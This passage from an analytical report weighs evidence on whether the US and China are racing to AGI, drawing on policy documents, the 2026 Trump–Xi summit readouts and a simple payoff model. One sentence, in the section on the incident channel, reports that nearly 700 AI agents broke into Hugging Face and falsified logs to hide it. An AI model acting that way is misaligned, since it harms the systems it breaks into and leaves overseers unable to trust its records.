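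A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The proposal closely fits the pursuit hypothesis, since it has a goal, a budget and an organisation. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters at the time that China was racing towards AGI too. He was also advising the head of Palantir, a defence contractor that sells AI to the military, and he later became an under secretary of state in Trump's second administration. But the recommendation was not binding, and the White House did not adopt it in either of its big AI initiatives of 2025.

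The first of these was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. It opens by stating that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). It also calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The plan's measures are less dramatic and include removing regulatory barriers, approving data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, above all for the Defense Department. Abroad, the administration wants allies to adopt the whole American "stack" of chips, models, software, applications and standards. According to The Wire China, the plan also expresses concern about political censorship built into Chinese models and about Chinese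 companies' influence on international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

All of this would make sense even if AI never reached human level. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares the plan to the Cold War space race, with a single finish line and a single victor. The comparison fits the plan's language better than its contents, because a country can lead in market share and standards one year and fall behind the next.

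Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order tells the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, so that AI models and agents can speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. It also compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, which makes it sound like the Commission's idea. A Chinese analyst who searched American documents for "Manhattan Project" would find both texts, and might well wrongly conclude that Washington had started a crash programme for AGI. Americans who search Chinese documents for "general AI" risk misreading them in much the same way.

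| Text | Force | Main aim | AGI a stated goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Binds agencies | Lead in trustworthy AI and use it for national security | No |
| Review Commission report, November 2024 | Advice to Congress | Get to AGI first | Yes |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House strategy | Global dominance through American technology | No |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Binds agencies | Faster science | No |
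| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Company controls and audits | No |

Biden's officials cared more about AGI than their memorandum suggests. According to Transformer, senior members of the administration grew increasingly concerned about it after ChatGPT's release. Washington policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. When Axios reporters spoke to Biden's top officials, every conversation returned to China, and the reporters concluded that every move had been "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The Wire China also describes a lead over China in AGI as a reported motive for the administration's chip controls.

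Someone who had read only Biden's memorandum would have concluded that his administration wanted leadership in AI but had no special interest in AGI, and would have missed part of the reason for its chip policy. The Chinese leadership is more secretive than Biden's White House was, so the near-absence of AGI from its plans is weaker evidence of a lack of interest than it might seem. But the American concern about AGI did leave a large public trace in the export controls. A serious but unannounced Chinese interest in AGI should leave one too, most likely in how the state distributes its chips.

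### Officials who doubt that AGI is near

Trump's second administration continued to describe AI development as a race, but several of its officials rejected the idea that AGI was about to arrive. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, wrote on X in August 2025 that the pessimists had been wrong to predict a rapid take-off, in which one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, because the leading models were bunched close together. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so neither remark is good evidence of what the administration believes now.

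Since he saw no finish line, Sacks defined winning as making sure that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He saw the United States as competing for customers, so he preferred Chinese companies to depend on American chips. A government that expects AGI soon, and thinks the first country to reach it will dominate, has good reason to keep the best chips away from its rival. The administration later let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either.

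The scepticism may also have been convenient. Nvidia wanted to sell the chips, and both Sacks and Krishnan came to government from technology investing. But if Sacks and Krishnan meant what they said, the administration's idea of victory in 2025 was close to the diffusion that Beijing was promoting, though Beijing set targets for using AI at home and Washington mostly wanted other countries to buy American technology.

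From China, American administrations look more alike than different. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who studies the United States, describes three stages in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). The first Trump administration targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration tried to control everything that goes into a frontier model, from chip-design software to high-bandwidth memory. The second Trump administration is also competing for customers around the world. Cai says all three regarded China as America's most important competitor in AI.

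### Trump on brakes and guardrails

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies asked for more government oversight, and Trump refused, as Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) reported on 14 September. That month he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speakerphone that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He thought people who criticised AI were helping those who didn't want it to happen, possibly including China.

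On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) both during training and after release. It must also have controls for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor must check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the board must oversee the process.

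Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out that no one can enforce it. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little unfair, because the companies accepted checks on training itself, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law. But the accord sets no capability level at which a company must stop and no limit on how fast companies may develop AI, so it is weak evidence of restraint.

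At the signing, Trump said the competition with China has "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place. He also said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety. The body he announced in October, the Super Intelligence Force, is under the director of national intelligence. That placement suggests a concern with security, but the concern could as easily be protecting American models from Chinese spies as protecting people from the models.

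His tone changed after the Democrats won the midterm elections. In November, CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, and he said the risks were manageable. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was willing to work with Democrats on them, so long as regulation didn't leave America in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that he did not say how far the safeguards should go. Later that month, in Shenzhen, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*.

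In the *60 Minutes* interview Trump also claimed that "China has no guardrails". This is wrong. China's internet regulator has issued binding rules on AI for years, although most cover content and products in use. In the worked example at the start, a government holds back only if it thinks the other side probably will too. If Trump would likewise accept limits on American companies provided that China had some of its own, better information about China could change his policy.

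Trump's other remarks make that hard to believe. Someone who thinks there is no second place may value winning alone above mutual restraint, and would then race whatever China did. Mutual restraint was also the best outcome in the example only because racing was dangerous, and Trump has called the worst of those dangers a hoax. We can say only that he made his offer on guardrails days after losing Congress, and that the rest of his record suggests he favours speed.

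### How the race argument works

The argument that Trump was making is much older than his second term. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large and lasting advantage.
2. China is trying to take that lead and isn't far behind.
3. The proposed law would slow American companies down.
4. It would not slow Chinese ones.
5. So the law would help China win.

The argument is very useful to lobbyists because they can make it against laws on many different subjects. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California was considering a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests for powerful models. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".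 OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Companies can also use the argument to raise money. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official eventually concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". The Chinese state's main AI project in those years was in fact the collection of small grants described earlier. Palantir and Scale AI, which prepares training data, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts.

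Anthropic and Nvidia both cite China to support opposite policies on chip exports. Anthropic says it is the reason to stop selling advanced chips to Chinese companies, while Nvidia says it is the reason to continue, because the Chinese will otherwise build their own. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Cai gives an example from Utah, where somebody linked local opponents of a data centre to China and later had to concede that there was no evidence of a link.

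The argument that America must stay ahead of China doesn't always persuade Congress. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", as Lawfare recounts, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. The legal scholars writing in Lawfare also dispute the argument's premise, saying that a lead may not last because AI knowledge leaks and rivals quickly copy it. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself would disagree, because a small lead could then grow too fast for rivals to close by copying.

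A company that profits from a claim may still be right, so the second step, about what China is doing, needs its own evidence.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a June 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, tests that step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the paper at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he finds the strong version of the story, in which two countries compete for superintelligence and lasting dominance, almost only in the West. Many of the people promoting that story stand to gain through investment, permissive regulation or influence. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly among companies headquartered in the United States.

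He does take AGI seriously, and thinks it plausible that AI will eventually become capable enough for the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. This is partly why he considers the fiction dangerous, since companies and governments that believe they are in such a race will be tempted to neglect safety and may start the race they fear. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line, about global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes how a race would begin.

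The case rests on what outsiders can see, and Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he could not see into China's defence sector. This gap is serious because a state that wanted to keep an AGI programme secret would probably put it there. A programme big enough to keep up with the American companies would be hard to hide, but a smaller one taking a different route to AGI might go unnoticed.

His conclusion also has less independent support than it appears. The Transformer article is based on a paper that its author wrote with him, and he co-wrote the Wire China piece. Rendall and colleagues agree with him but rely partly on his work, and they say more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The corporate motives he describes are well documented and explain why companies repeat the claim about China. But evidence that the claim is false has to come from China,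 and the plans and Party documents offer moderate support for him.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the best-known reply a year earlier in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument doesn't require China to be racing yet. It concerns what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for AGI, which he expected it to do once it understood what was at stake. He argued that AI might by then be improving itself so quickly that a lead of a few months could be decisive, so the United States should build a lead while it can. China's current Five-Year Plan doesn't rebut this argument, because it isn't evidence of what Beijing would do after changing its mind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in similar terms in 2024 for an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips.

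Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it, spending some months on making its AI safe without falling behind, while a country in a close race could not. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could make someone a dictator at home. More relevant here, they argue that Washington would have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

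The reply is logically sound, but it changes the claim. "China is racing" becomes "China would race", which is harder to check and a weaker reason for haste. It also makes China's decision depend partly on what Americans do. Aschenbrenner wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to beat China, and wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. It is hard to think of a better way to persuade Beijing that AGI is worth having. (He has since started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres.)

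Other writers think Beijing may already be starting to compete. Amadori and colleagues, who accept that there may be no real race yet, point to a trillion yuan that the Bank of China announced for AI and robotics, and to reports that the authorities had warned Chinese AI leaders against travelling to the United States. Both suggest that Beijing considers AI strategically important, which hardly anyone disputes. Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI his company's primary objective, but that doesn't show that the Politburo shares this goal.

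### Americans who want to slow down

By the summer of 2026, some of the people who had warned about China were asking for AI development to slow down. An open letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", made the same request. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026).

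This is less of a reversal for Amodei than it seems. If a lead over China gives American companies time to be careful, Anthropic can consistently demand both strict chip controls and a slower pace. Aschenbrenner's idea of giving up some of a lead is similar. But the plan needs a government that will protect the lead and companies that will all agree to use it to slow down, and neither was in place. The administration was selling chips to China. Zuckerberg had written in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which is the usual argument for racing. The accord that Amodei signed two and a half weeks after his essay included outside auditors, but none of its four commitments was about the pace of progress or cooperation with other countries.

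The executives' motives again deserve suspicion, because stricter rules might benefit the leading laboratories. Cai observes in Guancha.cn that start-ups and their investors worry that only large companies will be able to afford registration and safety evaluation. Still, a company that wants to reach AGI first makes a sacrifice by agreeing to slow down, and these statements went against what the same people had been telling Washington for years. They are therefore stronger evidence of sincere worry than another warning about China would have been.

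Members of Congress had raised concerns earlier. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal risk evaluation before release. Sanders, who later co-sponsored the bills to ban superintelligence, held a panel on Capitol Hill in 2026 with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". It is awkward for people who make the race argument to cite China's lack of restraint as the obstacle to slowing down while treating talks with the Chinese about restraint as disloyal.

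Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which could bring closer oversight, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. Investors seem to expect this, as the Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, its worst day since April 2025, amid fears that regulation would slow the industry and the building of data centres.

Stricter regulation need not restrain AGI development, though. Cai writes that Republicans fear early regulation would cause America to lose to China, while Democrats mostly worry about jobs, discrimination, copyright, privacy and the power of large companies, and fear that a public backlash over these issues would eventually damage American competitiveness. Both parties want to stay ahead of China. A Democratic Congress could therefore pass many AI laws and still leave companies as free to build AGI as they are now.

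## What the two governments told each other and the world, 2025 to 2026

A government risks little by what it tells foreigners, so these statements alone are poor evidence of what it wants. They are more useful when two governments describe the same conversation. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and each side gave its own account, partly in readouts, the official summaries that a government writes of its own meetings. A promise that both governments put on record commits each of them a little, but one that only a single government mentions may be a hope, a misunderstanding or a message for voters at home.

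### China's message to the world

In a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. As head of the Party's top science commission, Ding should know whether China has a crash programme for AGI. But he promised very little, because a country can avoid *unrestrained* competition and still compete hard. At Davos he also presented safety as a condition for going fast, comparing AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

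Six months later Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The White House had published its own AI Action Plan three days earlier, but the two plans have little in common. The Chinese plan's 13 points cover subjects such as infrastructure, data, open-source software, technical standards and help for poorer countries. On safety, it calls for risk testing, rules that vary with the level of risk, and the sharing of information about threats between countries. It proposes no limit on how capable an AI system may become. Unlike the AI+ plan, it contains no orders to Chinese officials, so Beijing would lose little by ignoring it.

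Li also proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year later, on 16 July 2026. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Xi then gave the conference's keynote, which he had not done before in its nine-year history. He offered 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

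Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference for the Asia Society, describes two interpretations of what Beijing wants from the organisation. Beijing may want a rival to the United Nations, which had held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva less than two weeks before, so that it can set standards before the UN does. Or it may want the organisation to complement the UN, whose proposed AI fund would do much the same work. Graylin thinks Beijing intends to compete with the UN, but that in substance the organisation complements it. On either interpretation, the organisation exists to spread AI to more countries and has little to do with AGI.

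Xi also spoke at length about keeping AI safe. A leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". But Graylin's contacts close to the Chinese regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that the authorities paid little attention to the possibility of advanced AI escaping human control, but thought they would be more willing to work with Americans against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Xi may take AI safety more seriously than his officials do, or he may have been telling foreigners what they wanted to hear.

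### Beijing, May, and Washington, September

Little about AI was made public after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The White House's fact sheet on the trip, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, poultry imports and the supply of yttrium, but not AI. Fudan University's centre for AI governance (2026) nevertheless credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The leaders may well have discussed AI without agreeing on anything the White House wanted to publicise.

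By September AI was near the top of the agenda. Officials discussed it during the trade consultations on the weekend before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel to deal with serious incidents. Trump's own expectations were low. On 24 September, the morning of the talks, he said of AI: "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) has the full remark.)

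The two governments did agree on two modest measures, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, and announced them in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

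Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also claimed both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The State Council's text doesn't support this claim. The name makes no substantive difference, but the discrepancy shows how much one government's account of an agreement can differ from the other's.

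Beijing's accounts have their own bias. According to the Chinese readout of the September talks, Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should continue their dialogue on it and cooperate more. Five days later he said in public that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He may have said something warmer in private, but it is more likely that Chinese officials chose the friendliest version of a vague remark. A readout is decent evidence of what the government issuing it wants on record, but poor evidence of what the other side thinks.

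Xi's part of the same readout is a more reliable guide to Beijing's position. He called both countries major AI powers that compete but have more to gain from cooperating, and said they should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. That last phrase is presumably a complaint about export controls. He said that humans must keep control of the technology and proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, but he did not propose that anyone slow its development.

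### Shenzhen, November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next summit to produce an exchange of best practices between the two sides for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was fairly ambitious, because testing methods can reveal a good deal about what the models can do.

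In the Chinese readout of 19 November, Xi's one sentence on AI says that China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout's paraphrase of Trump's reply lists "super intelligence", after farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. In September, Chinese officials had attributed the ordinary word for AI to Trump, so using "super intelligence" this time was a small concession to him, though Xi's own sentence still used the ordinary word. Trump later told reporters that Xi liked the new term too.

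The bigger claims came from Washington on 20 November, after the American delegation had flown home. Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that he gave no details or timetable. Still, the announcement was a change for Trump, who had spent the autumn resisting regulation. At the time, technology outages were causing him trouble at home and had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

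On the same day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the pledge in different ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover a drone choosing to fire at a truck, while the second would cover only the launch of major operations, which almost no generals plan to leave to software alone. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work or who would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

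Set side by side, the accounts look like this:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Yes, as the "SI Dialogue" (September) | Yes, as the "AI Dialogue" (September) |
| Channel for incidents | Yes (September) | Yes (September) |
| Both sides to say "super intelligence" | Yes (September) | No; Xi keeps the ordinary word, and the new term appears only in Trump's remarks (November) |
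| Keeping AI under human control | Bessent names it as a topic before the November summit | Xi calls for it in September and November |
| Joint guardrails | Trump, after the November summit | Absent from the November readout |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, after the November summit | Absent from the November readout |

Beijing has therefore confirmed the dialogue and the channel. The Chinese readout mentions neither the guardrails nor the military pledge, although an omission from a short summary is not a denial. After Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their readouts. Chinese officials could have done the same with Bessent's broader pledge. Perhaps Xi agreed only to a general principle that Bessent then made more specific, or perhaps the Chinese armed forces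 object to the pledge.

### Did the November dialogue happen?

It is unclear whether officials held the round of talks that both governments had scheduled for November. Analysts who spoke to VOA expected it around or during the Shenzhen summit. The Chinese readout doesn't mention a separate session, nor do reports of what Trump and Bessent told the press afterwards. The leaders did discuss AI, but neither government has pointed to a result such as a shared test or an agreed definition of an incident.

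The incident channel also looks less advanced than it did in September, when the two governments agreed to "establish" it. By 19 November they had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and its scope and operation were still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before a channel could work, each government would need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and hire technical staff to handle the reports. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country was a likely trigger. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs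 to hide it. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

If the two governments do build the channel, it will be better evidence of their attitudes than anything either leader has said about safety. A government that used it would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival and perhaps reveal what its models can do, so it would use the channel only if it feared the accident more than the embarrassment. But the channel would only help the two countries survive accidents, and would not oblige them to avoid the research that causes them. The Cold War teletype link between Washington and Moscow, similarly, did not stop either side from building missiles.

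Bessent suggested in September that later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That same month, Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, so his treasury secretary seems to take that danger more seriously than he does. If Graylin is right about Chinese regulators, they would be more willing to discuss the weapons than the agents.

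The next chance for an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026. Trade may well crowd out AI there, because the leaders have to settle a tariff deal covering $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### The speeches in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump also told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum that super intelligence (SI) was the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*).

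*Hindustan Times* printed the adjective as "robust" instead of "globalist". Trump probably said "globalist", which is a favourite word of his and fits the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The guardrails he announced the next day still seem to contradict his statement, because in the same sentence he also ruled out "anything to control" the technology, which would include a bargain with Xi. If he had rejected only globalist regulation, he might still have accepted a private bargain between two great powers.

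Xi's words on the same day clearly contrast with Trump's, and Euronews presented the two leaders as taking opposite approaches. The comparison is a little unfair to Trump, since he was speaking aloud and Xi's words come from one polished sentence in his government's summary. The day before, Xi had told an audience of chief executives that "unicorn companies and large AI models have emerged in large numbers" in China, and had asked the region's economies to coordinate more on AI (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, quoting the official translation). Xi sounded as proud of his country's AI companies as Trump is of America's. Both men want more AI and concede that it has dangers, but they differ over whether governments should deal with those dangers together.

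Xi's sentence about human control also uses an older phrase. His Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contained 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"), and the November readout repeats it character for character. A set phrase like this is settled policy, not a reaction to the alarming incidents of 2026. The repetition also suggests that Beijing saw no need to strengthen its position in those three years, although AI had become far more capable.

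Meanwhile, each government was organising other countries without the other. Four days before Trump's speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day but did not mention chips in its readout. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military pledge was unrelated to that competition.

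### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

After Americans called in September for frontier AI to be slowed, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Dario Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews. A government that wanted restraint could have welcomed the calls and offered to do its share. Trump had likewise dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage.

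ChinaTechNews links to a *Global Times* article for the state media's view. The *Global Times* doesn't speak for the leadership, and it's hard to tell how much of the criticism came from anyone senior. But Beijing did have grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also wanting to prevent it from becoming the dominant AI power. To Chinese officials, a slower pace combined with tight chip controls could look like a plan to keep the United States ahead.

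The tone had softened by the end of the month. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called dialogue with the United States "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all". He said China was ready to continue the talks and wanted the UN to have a central role in AI governance. His comments were friendlier than the earlier remark about "fearmongering", but they didn't address the proposal that companies coordinate the pace of progress. Trump was right about China's position in the narrow sense that neither government wanted to discuss slowing down.

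### Restraint, or the strategy of a country that is behind?

China asks for cooperation, human control and a role for the UN, while the American president rejects global rules. This doesn't prove that Beijing favours restraint and Washington doesn't, because a country that is behind has selfish reasons to ask for the same things. Rules that slow everyone hurt the leading country most. Open models undercut the leading country's prices and make other countries dependent on the follower's technology instead. Friendly talks may also persuade the leading country to relax its chip controls.

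There is good evidence for these motives. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing was trying to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. In November, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* said China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls". At the Shanghai conference, the request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. He notes that sceptics say each of Beijing's offers requires little of China and a lot of America.

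A preference for restraint can be selfish and still be real, however. In the worked example at the start, a government holds back only if it puts the chance *p* that the other will hold back above two-thirds. Suppose one country is behind and expects to do badly if both race, so that outcome is worth 1 to it instead of 2. Restraint is still worth 4*p*, but racing is now worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one-half. If *p* is 60%, the country that is behind would hold back (2.4 against 2.2), while a country with the original payoffs would race (2.4 against 2.6).

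Such a country would mean what it said about restraint, but it would change its mind once it caught up, because its payoffs would return to the original ones and 60% would no longer be enough. An American negotiator should therefore worry less about whether Beijing is sincere today than about whether an agreement would survive a Chinese lead. Chinese participants in Shanghai doubted that the United States would honour an agreement at all, which in the model means a low *p* on their side too.

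China's interest in AI safety is probably not just a tactic to hold back the United States. If it were, China should have welcomed the proposals by heads of American laboratories to slow down, and it should have publicized Trump's promise of guardrails. It did neither. China also remained interested in safety after DeepSeek's success showed that it was closer to the frontier than most people had thought. Xi warned the Politburo of "unprecedented" risks a few months later, and in 2026 he attended the Shanghai conference himself.

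The evidence that Beijing wants to restrain AGI is weaker still. Xi praises open source, but a government that feared losing control of AI would be nervous about open models, because no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The restrictions that Chinese authorities considered in July for their most capable models were aimed at foreigners' access, not at slowing development at home. One would also expect a worried government to offer a concession, such as a limit on its own companies, if only to test whether Washington would respond. Beijing has not publicly offered one.

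The evidence best fits a Chinese leadership that wants AI everywhere, worries about accidents and misuse, and would like rules as long as they don't hold China back. Diplomacy alone can't show whether it would accept rules that did hold China back. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If he is right, accepting a limit now would mean giving up a contest China still hopes to win.

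### What neither government has offered

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to limit its own development of AI. Neither has proposed a maximum size for training runs, a capability that nobody should build, or a point at which work should pause. The military pledge restricts how armed forces use AI but would not stop a laboratory from building AGI. The dialogue and the incident channel are for exchanging information. Only Trump's joint guardrails could in principle limit development, and nobody has said what they are.

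Trump's record makes a real limit on AI unlikely, but his statements have changed quickly. On 24 September he wanted to leave AI where it was, on 29 September he refused to work with Xi on governing it, and on 19 November he opposed "anything to control" it. A day later he announced guardrails with Xi. Beijing's position has been much steadier and commits it to almost nothing. In Shenzhen the two leaders agreed to write an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". If both the Chinese and English versions of that plan include Trump's guardrails and address how either country trains its models, that would be the first sign that both governments are prepared to restrain themselves.

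## What advisers, scientists and military theorists say

Neither Xi nor Trump is an AI specialist, so their beliefs about AGI depend partly on their advisers. Chinese scientists with access to the leadership have published conflicting views on how to build AGI and whether anyone could control it, and two military theorists have written about how it would affect war. In the United States, the advisers with the best access are often the people who build the models.

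### How advice reaches the top in China

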